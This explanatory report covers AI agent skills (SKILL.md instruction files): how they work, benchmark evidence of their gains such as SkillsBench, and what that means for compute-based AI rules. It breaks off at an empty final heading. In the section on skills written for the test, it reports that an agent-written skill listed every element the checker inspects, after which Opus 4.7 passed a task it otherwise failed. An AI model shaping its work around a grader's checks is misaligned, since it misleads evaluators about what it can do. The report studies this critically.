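# AI capabilities distributed as plain-text instruction files, and how they can be governed

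## What are instruction files, and how can text change what an AI system can do?

An instruction file is a stored text that tells an AI agent how to do some kind of work. It can be a single line about date formats or a folder of documents and programs. Since late 2025 the best-known form has been the skill, a folder built around a file named SKILL.md, which an agent opens when a task calls for it. People write skills in ordinary language, copy them like any other file, and use the same skill with models from different companies. A good skill can make an agent better at the task it describes without retraining the model.

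### Weights, context, scaffold and agent

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Apart from a little randomness, its output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers inside the model, often many billions of them. Training sets them at great expense, and they don't change afterward. The context is the text the model receives when it runs: the user's request, standing instructions from whoever operates the product (the "system prompt"), files opened along the way and a record of earlier steps. Every user of a given model gets the same weights, but the context differs from one conversation to the next.

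A model on its own only produces text. To get work done, engineers put it inside a scaffold, often called a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, manages its context and runs it in a loop. *SkVM* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a study of how skills behave on different models, describes that loop. The model receives a task and writes a request to use a tool, such as reading a file or running a command. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again with the longer text. This repeats until the task is done. The model and scaffold together make up an agent. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents of this kind. A skill's instructions reach the model as text in the context, like everything else in the loop.

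### Why text can stand in for a change of weights

A model given three English words with their French translations, then a fourth word alone, will usually supply the missing translation. Researchers call this in-context learning. They only partly understand why it works so well, but they can describe some of the arithmetic exactly.

Most language models are stacks of similar blocks. In each block an attention layer first blends information from the rest of the context into the model's representation of the current token, and a second network, whose first step is multiplication by a weight matrix W, then processes the result. Call the attention layer's output *a* when some instruction is absent from the context, and *a + d* when it is present. With the instruction, the second network starts from W(a + d). Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, asked whether one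 could delete the instruction, add some matrix M to the weights, and get the same result. That requires (W + M)a = W(a + d), or more simply Ma = Wd. The smallest matrix that satisfies this is

M = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

and multiplying it by *a* does give back Wd. So for a given token, an instruction in the context has the same effect on the output as a small, precisely defined edit to the weights. The computer never makes the edit; the two calculations simply agree. *Learning without training* proves this for a simplified block and then for stacks of them, and *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) carries the proof over to newer designs. In its tests on Gemma 3, a Google model, a patched copy without the context generated the same tokens as the original with it.

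The matching edit changes with every token because M depends on *a* and *d*, so nobody can save it as a permanently improved model. The identity also holds for any text, including nonsense, and Dherin and colleagues point out that it holds even for a network with random, untrained weights. It explains how text can act like a change of weights, but it does not measure how much useful ability a text can add. The formula does hint at a limit. The instruction enters only through *d*, which W multiplies, so the text can act only through weights that training has already set. For example, a page of advice on proving theorems will do little for a model that cannot do algebra.

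### What is in a skill, and when the agent reads it

Agent Skills' *Specification*, the public document that defines the skill format, requires a folder containing a SKILL.md file that opens with a short header. The header must include a name and a description. The name may have at most 64 characters, in lowercase letters, digits and hyphens, and must match the folder's name. The description may have at most 1,024 characters and should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description; the better version lists extracting text, filling forms and merging files, and includes words a user is likely to type. Optional fields cover the licence, the software the skill needs, extra metadata and, experimentally, the tools the agent may use without asking.

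The body follows the header and contains the instructions. It can take any format, though the specification recommends numbered steps, sample inputs and outputs, and common edge cases. Three subfolders can be added beside SKILL.md: "scripts" for code the agent can run, "references" for longer documents, and "assets" for templates, images and data.

An agent loads a skill in three stages, an approach the Agent Skills project calls "progressive disclosure". In discovery, when the agent starts up, it loads only the name and description of each installed skill into its context, which takes about 100 tokens per skill. In activation, when a task matches a description, the agent reads the full SKILL.md, whose instructions should be under 5,000 tokens. In execution, the agent follows those instructions, opening reference files or running scripts as needed. An agent with a hundred skills therefore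 starts with roughly 10,000 tokens of names and descriptions, while loading all the instructions at startup could take half a million.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* illustrates the process with a skill for handling PDF documents. At the start, the context contains the system prompt, the names and descriptions of the installed skills, and the user's message. The agent, Claude, runs a command to read the skill's SKILL.md, which mentions two other files. One of them is about filling in forms, and Claude reads it before starting on the document because the task involves a form.

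Working in stages saves tokens and helps keep long instructions from getting in the way. The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that detailed text can become "a source of reasoning noise". *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (2026) compared staged loading with loading everything up front and found that the staged version used fewer tokens, worked more reliably and was better at finding the right skill, but was slower. An agent has to open a skill for its instructions to have any effect, but the list of descriptions grows with every skill someone installs, and *SkillBrowser* (2026) notes that a long list may make it harder for an agent to pick the right one.

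### A skill at work

Suppose the volunteers at a community garden keep a rain gauge and record its readings in a file. One of them might write this skill:

```
---
name: rain-gauge-totals
description: Works out monthly rainfall from the garden's rain gauge file. Use when someone asks how much rain fell in a month.
---
1. Readings are in tenths of a millimetre. 999 means a blocked gauge.
2. We read the gauge at 9 a.m., so count each reading toward the day before.
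3. Leave out the 999s, add up the month, then divide by ten.
4. Count the days without a reading. If there are more than three, give no total.
5. Report the total in millimetres and the number of missing days.
```

Now someone asks an agent how much rain fell in March. The file has 32 rows, from 1 March to 1 April, each with a date and a whole number.

Without the skill, the agent opens the file and adds up the rows dated March, which total 1,569, including one value of 999. A capable model will probably suspect that 999 is a code for missing data, because many datasets use such codes, and leave it out, which brings the sum to 570. Since 570 millimetres is a lot of rain for one month, it may also guess that the readings are in tenths and answer 57.0 mm. These are reasonable guesses, but the answer is still wrong because the file doesn't include the volunteers' rule that each reading counts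 towards the day before. The reading of 120 on 1 March therefore belongs to February, and the reading of 30 on 1 April belongs to March.

With the skill installed, its name and description are already in the context when the question arrives. The question matches the description, so the agent reads the rest of the file. It takes the readings from 2 March to 1 April, drops the 999, adds the others to get 480, and divides by ten. It replies that 48.0 mm fell, with one day missing. The model, the scaffold and the data are the same in both runs. For a strong model, the difference between 57 mm and 48 mm comes from one line about when people read the gauge. A weaker model, which might have reported 1,569 mm, also benefits from the lines about units and blocked readings.

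### What a skill can and cannot supply

The rain skill contains facts missing from the file, a sequence of steps, and a check that stops the agent from giving a total when too many days are missing. A skill can also contain code. Chen and colleagues separate skills that add knowledge from skills that hold a model to a particular way of working when it would otherwise improvise. One PDF skill does both. It explains how to extract tables with one code library and tells the model to merge files with a second library instead of an outdated one. A debugging skill may contain no new facts. It requires the agent to reproduce the fault, trace the cause, make a fix and test it. A strong model can already perform these steps but may skip them.

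Chen and colleagues used a language model to help classify 15,063 skills with more than 100 downloads each. About 52% mainly explained how to use a tool, 28% mainly set out a procedure, and 20% guided the writing of text, code or designs. So the typical popular skill is more like a user manual than a new method of reasoning. Such skills still matter because an agent that cannot use the right tool cannot finish the job. According to a summary in *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026), tests so far suggest that skills written by people raise scores, while those written by models do not.

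A skill cannot give a model the ability to follow it. Chen and colleagues tested a slide-making skill that recommends a particular code library. Two stronger models scored 100 with it. A smaller one, Devstral Small, mistook the library for a command-line tool and kept running commands that failed. Without the skill, it used a different library and scored 95. The scaffold also affects performance. With one scheduling skill, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100 in a minimal scaffold and 0 in a fuller one, where the longer context led it to produce badly formatted output.

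A text file also does not give an agent access to tools or data. A skill for querying a company's sales database is useless to an agent without a login, and instructions for a program do not help if that program is not installed. Angie Jones, writing in *Agent Skills* for the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts the format, says the agent "still needs the right access and capabilities". Skills can move between products, but Griffiths (2026) observes in *Build once, run on any agent* that tools and permissions stay with the product that runs the skill.

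### Prompts, standing instructions, tools and fine-tuning

Once a skill is loaded into the context, it is simply part of the prompt. In OpenAI's hosted environment, skill instructions have the same priority as anything else the user provides. Unlike a prompt typed into a chat, which helps once and which a person has to remember, a skill is stored on disk or online where others can get it, with a name and a description that help an agent find it. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* advises making one "when you keep pasting the same instructions" into a chat.

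AGENTS.md files are also instruction files, but they hold standing guidance for a software project, such as how to run the tests. A software team puts one in the project, and the agent reads it whatever the task. Claude Code's equivalent is CLAUDE.md, and Anthropic suggests moving part of that file into a skill once that part has grown from a fact into a procedure. If people asked about rainfall once a month, keeping the rain instructions in an AGENTS.md file would waste context.

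Tool connections let an agent act on the world, such as by sending an email or cancelling an order, or fetch live information, such as today's stock. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside services. OpenAI recommends tools for live data and outside actions, and skills for repeatable procedures. The two often work together, because a skill can explain when to use a tool and how to check the result.

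Fine-tuning is the only one of these that changes the model, by training it further on chosen examples to produce new weights. It requires computing power, data, and either a copy of the weights or a provider willing to run the training, while writing a skill requires only a text editor. But a fine-tuned model's new behavior is present in every conversation, with no need to load a file or match a description.

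### Skills as software

The phrase "plain text" can mislead, because program code is plain text too. Chen and colleagues found that 75% of the skills they classified contained code-like fragments, such as commands for the agent to copy and adapt. Some skills come with complete programs. OpenAI's sample skill for summarising data tables has a short SKILL.md and a Python script that computes the statistics, writes a report and draws a chart. The agent mainly has to run the script and check that the report and chart exist.

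This division of labour makes sense because a script does the same thing each time, and sorting a long list with code takes far less computation than having a model write the list out in order. A script can also run without entering the context. This is efficient, as Anthropic says, but it also means that an agent can execute code the model has not read. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Skills*, warned that skills let Claude execute code and advised users to stick to trusted sources.

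A skill with scripts is partly ordinary software, so a reviewer has to read the code as well as the prose. The prose is harder to check by machine. The specification's validation tool tests whether the header is well formed and the names follow the rules, but no comparable test can establish what an agent will do after reading the prose instructions, and its behavior may differ from model to model.

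### From a Claude feature to a shared standard

Anthropic launched skills on 16 October 2025 for its Claude apps, Claude Code and its programming interface. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), the idea came from work on Claude Code, which often lacked the procedural knowledge that business tasks need. Within weeks of the launch, outside developers had published thousands of skills and written software to load them into rival products. On 18 December, Anthropic published the format as an open standard.

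In *Agent Skills*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified". Both qualities help explain its adoption, since a format that developers can read in a few minutes is easy to support, and the vague parts let each company do things its own way. The coding tools Cursor and VS Code were among the first adopters. OpenAI was not on the list at launch, but it added skills to Codex's documentation within two days. By April 2026, a command-line tool from the code-hosting company GitHub (2026) could install skills into six agents, including ones from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. That spring, Agent Skills' *Client Showcase* also listed Mistral's coding assistant, ByteDance's TRAE and the data platforms Snowflake and Databricks.

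On 22 October 2026 Anthropic handed the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. By then, Anthropic counted more than 70 products that supported it, including ChatGPT, and a million published skills. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and elsewhere now maintain it as individuals. The foundation also hosts AGENTS.md and MCP as separate projects. At the handover, a year after launch, versioned releases and security guidance for people who write and install skills were still proposals on the roadmap.

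### Why this matters for rules about models

Many rules for advanced AI focus on controlling the trained model. Developers and regulators estimate its abilities from the computing power and data used in training, test it before release, and guard its weights. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this model-level governance and argue that it works less well as more capability comes from outside the model. They count prompts, tools and scaffolds among the sources of what they call "systems gain", which often costs little compared with training and spreads freely once someone has found the recipe. Skills are a convenient way to write down such recipes, and a developer cannot test a model before release with skills that other people write later. Most systems built on top of models, in their view, do not meaningfully advance the frontier of capability, but a few do. Their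 example is Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that combined a language model with tools such as a debugger and found a previously unknown software vulnerability. How much the rules need to change depends on how large the gains from text are and whether they extend to dangerous work.

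## How much do skill files improve performance, and how is the gain measured?

Agents complete about 16 percentage points more of their tasks on average when people supply a suitable skill for each one. Most of that gain disappears when agents have to find a skill themselves in a large public collection. Both results come from paired tests, in which the same agent attempts the same tasks with and without a skill.

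### The paired design

In a paired test, the same model, in the same scaffold, attempts the same task with and without the skill installed. Results vary from run to run, so researchers repeat each version several times, starting each run from a clean copy of the files. A program then checks the result, for instance by comparing the totals in a spreadsheet with the correct ones, and records a pass or a fail. The pass rate is the percentage of runs that pass, calculated for each task and then averaged over all the tasks.

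The lift is the difference between the two pass rates, in percentage points:

lift = with − without

An agent that passes 90% of the time without help can gain at most 10 points, while one that passes 20% of the time can gain 80. Researchers therefore often report the normalised gain as well. This measure comes from research on physics teaching, and it divides the lift by the room for improvement:

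normalised gain = (with − without) / (100 − without)

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the first benchmark built to compare performance with and without skills. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 22.0% of the time without skills and 45.3% with them, a gain of 23.3 points. The largest possible gain was 78.0 points, so the normalised gain is 23.3 / 78.0, or about 30%.

Li and colleagues point out a weakness in the second measure, normalised gain. An agent that goes from 90% to 95% has a normalised gain of 50%, and so does one that goes from 10% to 55%, although the skill helped the second agent far more. It therefore makes sense to read the two measures together. The compute-equivalent gain estimates how much extra training would have produced the same improvement, which neither measure shows.

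### SkillsBench

Contributors from universities and companies submitted 322 tasks to SkillsBench, and its maintainers accepted 86. Each task has a written instruction, data files, a reference solution, a program that checks the result, and one or more skills. One task is to compare a hedge fund's holdings across two quarters, and another is to fix a known security hole in a server. Half of the tasks would take a specialist between one and four hours.

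Li and colleagues ran 84 of the 86 tasks, from 11 domains. They left out one that needed a graphics processor and one whose checking program kept timing out. They tested seven configurations, each pairing a model with a scaffold: four Claude models in Claude Code, two Gemini models in Gemini CLI, and GPT-5.2 in Codex. They tested each configuration without skills and with curated skills, which people had written for the tasks. They also tested five of the seven with skills that the agent first wrote for itself. The experiment produced 7,308 valid runs.

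Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%, a gain of 16.2 points when calculated from unrounded rates. All seven configurations improved, by between 13.6 and 23.3 points. Gains varied much more by domain, from 4.5 points in software engineering and 6.0 in mathematics to 41.9 in manufacturing and 51.9 in healthcare. Li and colleagues think skills help most where training data contain little about how the work is done. That fits the pattern, since training data include a great deal of code and not much about converting laboratory units between hospitals. But healthcare had only two tasks and manufacturing three, so a few more tasks could easily change those two figures.

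Skills lowered the pass rate on 16 of the 84 tasks. The largest drop, 39.3 points, came on a task about merging product taxonomies.

One of the large gains came on a task that required building Excel pivot tables from population and income data. Without the skill, agents loaded the data correctly but could not make the pivot tables. Codex rearranged the numbers by hand instead, and failed 10 of the 23 checks. The skill gives step-by-step instructions for creating a pivot table with a particular code library. The models could already write code that uses a library, but they lacked this procedure.

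### Version 1.1 and newer models

The June 2026 revision of SkillsBench, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), has 87 tasks in 8 domains. Papers that use the benchmark report 84, 85, 86 or 87 tasks. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compared the new list with an earlier one of 86 and found 79 tasks in common. Seven tasks had left the main set and eight had joined it. Some of the shared tasks also have new instructions, skills or files. Scores from different versions are therefore not directly comparable. The public release, BenchFlow's *SkillsBench v1.1*, keeps another 14 tasks outside the main set because they need login credentials or do not work with the testing software.

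Li and colleagues ran the 87 tasks on 18 configurations, three times with skills and three times without, for 9,396 runs. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a lift of 16.6 points. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Scaffold | Without skills | With skills | Lift (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5 | 67.3 | 15.8 | 32.6 |
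| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8 | 66.5 | 19.7 | 37.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenHands | 45.7 | 54.1 | 8.4 | 15.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0 | 61.2 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1 | 53.1 | 11.1 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | OpenHands | 41.1 | 48.2 | 7.1 | 12.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 60.8 | 24.8 | 38.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8 | 52.8 | 19.0 | 28.7 |
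| GLM 5.1 | OpenHands | 32.7 | 58.4 | 25.7 | 38.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | OpenHands | 16.0 | 20.1 | 4.1 | 4.9 |

Healthcare is no longer a separate domain, and the gains vary less between domains. They range from 9.7 points for mathematics and operations research to 28.8 for natural science, with software engineering at 11.6 and cybersecurity at 18.9.

Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 or 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10.1. The five tasks with the longest instructions gained 0.7 points. Li and colleagues conclude that short, focused skills work better. They may be right, but they are comparing different tasks, and tasks that need four skills may be harder to improve.

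### Skills that models write for themselves

In the first version of SkillsBench, agents that wrote their own skills before starting a task scored 1.3 points lower on average than agents with none. Their skills were often too vague to help. In one typical line, an agent recommended using a common data library "for data processing" without giving any details.

Version 1.1 separates the writing from the solving. One session studies the task and writes a skill, and a fresh session attempts the task with it. Pass rates fell further below the no-skills level, by 8.1 points for Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li and colleagues read some of the runs and found that bad advice was only part of the cause. In 10 of the 12 runs they examined from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skill. In Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes used up the session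 before the agent had solved the task.

Bad advice caused some of the failures. One skill stated that the coordinates in a 3D scan were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. The agent ran the script without question and reported a mass that was off by a factor of a thousand. Li and colleagues later changed the checking program to accept the millimetre reading as well, so that failure was partly due to the test.

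These experiments show that a model gains nothing by writing down advice before it has solved the problem, but they don't rule out that models can write useful skills. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a system that writes skills only from runs that a checker has confirmed as successful. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, a small model called Qwen3-8B practised on one set of games, and skills drawn from its own successes raised its pass rate in unfamiliar rooms by 32.6 points. Feedback seems to matter for editing too. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) found that when a language model rewrote a curated skill in one pass, without feedback from results, success fell by 5.0 to 13.3 points. A simple program that only deleted sentences did not cause such a drop.

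### When the agent has to find the skill

SkillsBench gives the agent the right skills and few others. Someone who has installed dozens of skills, or whose agent searches a public registry, is in a different position. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, collected 34,198 real skills from public sources and ran 84 SkillsBench tasks under increasingly realistic conditions. With Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, the results were:

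| What the agent had | Pass rate (%) | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 35.4 | – |
| Curated skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4 | 20.0 |
| Curated skills, loaded if the agent chose to | 51.2 | 15.8 |
| Curated skills mixed with similar-looking ones | 43.5 | 8.1 |
| A search of the whole collection, curated skills included | 40.1 | 4.7 |
| A search of the collection without the curated skills | 38.4 | 3.0 |

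The agent lost some of the gain at every stage. With only the curated skills installed, it loaded all of them in 49% of runs, and this fell to 31% when other skills were added. The best search method put 65.5% of the right skills among its first five results. When the curated skills were removed, the agent had only general advice to adapt, and it loaded any skill in only 16% of runs.

Version 1.1 of SkillsBench reports that discovering skills is "usually not the bottleneck", but Li and colleagues count a run as successful discovery once the agent opens any of the task's skills, and they don't add distracting skills.

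In the hardest setting, two open-weight models scored slightly lower with skills than without them. Kimi K2.5 fell from 21.8% to 19.8%, and Qwen3.5 from 20.5% to 19.7%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that irrelevant skills mislead weaker models. With three runs on each of 84 tasks, differences this small could also be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues also tested skills on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general benchmark of command-line work for which nobody had written special skills. Opus 4.6 searched the collection, rewrote the skills it found to suit each task, and used the result. Its pass rate rose from 57.7% to 65.5%, a normalised gain of about 18%. This is better evidence about everyday use than the SkillsBench figures, because the people who wrote the skills had never seen the tasks. However, some of the improvement may come from the extra time the agent spent studying each task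 while it rewrote the skills.

Public skills can also make an agent perform worse. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) paired 98 public software skills with real code projects. The few skills that helped supplied steps the agent would have skipped, and raised scores by as much as 17.7 points. The worst lowered scores by as much as 17.0 points, because the agent copied the skill's templates even where the task's instructions called for something else.

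Which row of the table matters depends on who is using the agent. A casual user who installs a large bundle of skills will get results near the bottom of the table. Someone determined to get a particular result can pick the skill by hand and tell the agent to load it, which recovers most of the gain. The upper rows are therefore more relevant to misuse.

### What one added rule does

People revise skills much as they do code, and comparing versions shows the effect a small change in wording can have. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced the history of 3,159 public skills and compared the first and last versions of the 2,608 whose text had changed. In 55% of these, someone had added or deleted a rule or a numbered step.

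The study focuses on added rules that name something specific, such as a command or a file. For each rule, a language model wrote a request that needed the rule but did not mention it. The researchers then gave the request to the same model twice, once with the old skill and once with the new one. In one project, for example, a new line told agents to run the command "allium check", and the share of answers that did so rose from 7% to 99%.

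Wang and colleagues found that adding a rule raised the share of answers that followed it by an average of 41 percentage points across 16 open-weight models. Five closed models gained about as much. Because naming the right command is easier than finishing a job with it, they also gave 80 tasks to four agents that could run commands. These agents took the required action 23 points more often with the new skill. Human judges who did not know which version was in use rated the finished work of three of the agents and found it correct 10 points more often with the new skill. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, the increase was 6 points, with too few cases to rule out no improvement.

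In those runs the whole skill was already in the context. When the agents saw only the name and description and had to decide whether to read the rest, the gain in required actions fell from 23 points to 12. Wang and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of later code changes in the relevant part of a project needed the added rule, so even a good new rule helps only a little on an average request. An agent that has loaded the skill also uses more tokens whether or not the rule applies. Having the skill's text in the context raised the number of tokens per task by 37% to 57%.

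*Agent Skill Evolution* also tests whether skills improve performance simply by making the context longer, which Li and colleagues did not test in SkillsBench. Wang and colleagues padded old skills with unrelated text to match the length of the revision and found no detectable effect. They ran this check on four fairly small models, and all the models in their study ran with extended reasoning off, so the most capable systems may respond somewhat differently.

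### Skills written for the test

The same contributor usually wrote both a SkillsBench task and its skills. *SkillsBench Review*, a published critique, praises the paired design but objects to this arrangement. The task's author had submitted the skill in every case its reviewers looked at. The skill for the hedge fund task includes a script for comparing holdings between the second and third quarters of 2025, the same quarters as the task. The skill doesn't contain the answer, but someone other than the task's author would be unlikely to write one that fit so well. Liu and colleagues make a similar complaint about a task on flood days at river gauges. Its three skills together come close to a full solution, since they explain how to download the water levels, give the address of the flood thresholds and supply code for counting the days.

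To keep skills from giving answers away, SkillsBench bans them from containing the task's file names, its special numbers, the commands that solve it or the expected output. Automated checks and human reviewers look for violations. But when Li and colleagues studied the ten tasks with the largest gains, they found that some of the skills spelled out the exact file format that the checking program looks for, so an agent with such a skill has partly learned how to pass the test. The clearest leak came from a skill that an agent wrote for itself inside the test environment. It listed every page element the checker would inspect, and Opus 4.7 then passed every run of a task that it always failed with the curated skill.

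SkillsBench's task selection probably inflates the average further. Under its rules, tasks should be "significantly easier with Skills", and reviewers reject a task if skills make no measurable difference. That is a sensible way to build a sensitive test, but it means the 16-point gain is an average over tasks selected because skills affect them. The skills are also unusually good, averaging 10.1 on a 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general.

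*SkillsBench Review* raises three other objections to the benchmark. Contributors could earn co-authorship of the paper, which appeals more to graduate students than to nurses or lawyers, and the first version had no legal tasks. A program has to be able to check every answer, which rules out work that depends on judgement, such as deciding whether a court would enforce a contract clause. Because every task comes with its skill, the benchmark does not test the ability to find one. The review concludes that the 16.2-point gain "may be an upper bound", and the study by Liu and colleagues supports that for ordinary use.

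Li and colleagues had conceded part of this in the first version, where they called their setup "an optimistic scenario". Version 1.1 addresses some of the other points. Every domain now has at least five tasks, and the paper states that contributors draw their skills from public sources or earlier experience rather than writing them for the benchmark. Li and colleagues kept the automatic checks because, they say, a language model judge would give less consistent marks. SkillsBench has not adopted the review's main proposal, which was for one person to write the task and another, who has seen only a general description of the work, to write the skill.

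In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026), who work at Tessl, a company with its own skill registry, evaluated about 500 public skills, far more than SkillsBench covers. They had one model generate some 1,000 tasks from the skills and another score the results, partly on whether the agent reached the goal and partly on whether it followed the skill's preferences. An agent that has never seen a skill can only guess at its preferences, so the second score favours agents that have the skill almost by design. The goal score is the better measure of what an agent can do.

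### Scaffolds and noise

The same skills can help the same model more in one scaffold than in another. Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands. The first version of SkillsBench tested each model only in its own maker's scaffold, so it could not separate the model's effect on the gain from the scaffold's. For *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) plan to run 11 recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, in each of four scaffolds. They will also switch the agent's memory on and off, because an agent that remembers an earlier success may no longer need the skill. They have published the design and the first four tasks, but no results yet.

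Pass rates also vary by chance. In version 1.1, each pass rate is based on 261 runs, and by Li and colleagues' formula, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because the three runs of each task are not independent. The 4.1-point lift for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite could therefore be due to chance. The mean lift is much steadier: in the first version, doubling the runs from five to ten for two models on the hardest tasks changed it by no more than 1.2 points.

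The list of tasks that skills make worse deserves the same caution. Version 1.1 counts 13, with a largest drop of 7.4 points. Each task has 54 runs with skills and 54 without, so 7.4 points is a difference of four runs, and several of the smaller drops are differences of one or two. Li and colleagues read some of the failed runs and found a plausible cause: the skill prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked. The 39-point drop in the first version is too large to be chance, but how often skills do harm is still unclear.

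### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

The average gain from skills hardly changed between the two versions of SkillsBench, even though the average score without skills rose from 24.3% to 33.9%. This suggests that skills don't matter less as models improve, but the evidence is weak because the tasks and scaffolds also changed.

Comparing models within one scaffold is fairer. Version 1.1 tested 15 models in OpenHands. The four that did best without skills gained 10.6 points on average, the next eight gained 19.3, and the weakest three 13.2. This suggests that the models in the middle benefit most, because the strongest already have much of the knowledge in the skills and the weakest have trouble following them. There are exceptions, such as GPT-5.5, which scored highest without skills but still gained 15.8 points.

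Other studies differ on whether older or weaker models gain more from skills. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) studied agents that build up a library of skills while doing research. GPT-6 Sol used about one stored skill for every two prompts, while the older open-weight model gpt-oss-120b used six or seven per prompt and gained more from improvements to the library. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, found several reports of larger relative gains for weaker models, but warns that the studies define gain differently and use different scaffolds. *Agent Skill Evolution* compared older and newer models from the same families and found no clear difference in how much an added rule helped.

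A pass-or-fail test can make skill files look most useful to strong models even if the files improve every model's work by a similar amount. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) found that all the models it tested gained between 5.1 and 7.4 points when runs could earn partial credit. When a run counted only if it met every requirement, the stronger models gained far more, because they were more likely to get the last details right.

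A lift near zero is also hard to interpret. The model may already know what the skill teaches, or it may fail both with and without the skill. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test of 49 public software skills in which 39 made no difference. For 24 of those, the agent passed every time with or without the skill. For the other 15, its pass rate was also unchanged, but it was below 100%, so there was room to improve. *Beyond Gain* recommends first checking how well the model does without the skill, then checking that the skill helps at least one other model. If it helps none, the task may just be easy.

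Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the skills contain. A later model can learn a general method in training, such as how to debug a program, but not a local fact, such as when volunteers read a rain gauge. *Agent Skill Evolution* supports this distinction. Rules that named a command or file missing from the old skill raised compliance by 51 to 66 points, while rules about something the old skill already mentioned raised it by about 8. Better models should therefore make many how-to skills redundant, while private and very recent information should keep its value.

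Some skills also lose their value because the tools they describe change. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on six successive versions of a large set of software services, in which tools were renamed, split up or merged. Existing methods for learning skills gave agents an early advantage that did not reliably last as the tools changed. A measured gain may therefore not last unless the skill is maintained.

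## How does a gain from text compare with a gain from training compute?

On some tasks, good instructions improve a model as much as several times more training compute would, but on others they do almost nothing. Researchers compare the two kinds of improvement using a measure called compute-equivalent gain. The comparison matters for policy because some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

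### Reading the gain off a curve

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Suppose a model trained with compute C, plus some enhancement such as a better prompt, performs as well as a plain model trained with a larger amount, C′. Then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

To find C′, researchers need to know how plain models improve with compute. For example, three plain models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute might score 30%, 45% and 60% on a test, so each tenfold increase adds 15 points. If a page of instructions raises the middle model's score from 45% to 54%, the 9-point gain is 0.6 of what a tenfold increase adds. That is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^0.6, or about 4. A plain model would need about 40 units of compute to score 54%, so the page has a compute-equivalent gain of about 4.

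The answer depends heavily on how steeply the score rises with training compute. If each tenfold increase in compute added only 3 points, matching the same 9-point gain would take three tenfold increases, or 1,000 times the compute. The page of instructions would be no better than before, but training would be a much less effective way to raise the score.

Researchers who have too few models to draw a curve can still estimate a minimum gain. If a small model with the enhancement beats a plain model trained with 20 times as much compute, the gain is equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

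### The 2023 estimates

Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) and applied it to results from other researchers' papers. They sorted enhancements into five types: teaching a model to use tools, changing its prompt, building a scaffold around it, generating several answers and choosing one, and fine-tuning on better data. Most examples had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training, and the prompts and scaffolds required no training.

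With a few solved examples in its prompt, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights beat the 175-billion-weight version without examples on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests. The larger model had used about 26 times as much training compute, so the gain from the examples was more than 26-fold. On two other tests, the gain was only about 2-fold. Prompting a model to reason step by step gave a gain of about 9-fold on some maths problems and less on others. The gains from step-by-step prompting were smaller when Davidson and colleagues checked them with data from newer models.

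Their main scaffolding estimate concerns LATS, an agent that explores several possible solutions, tests them and reflects on its failures. On a programming test, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt. If GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, that implies a gain equivalent to more than ten times the training compute. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so the ratio is an outside estimate. LATS also used about 80 times as much computation per answer.

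These estimates are three years old and predate skills. Since then, developers have trained models to do some of what they once had to be prompted to do. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first "reasoning model", trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that its gain over GPT-4o on a test of difficult science questions was equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 9. Across several models and tests, the central estimate was about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. For Anthropic's models, about half of the gain came from the new training and half from letting the model think for longer.

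### Where the measure breaks down

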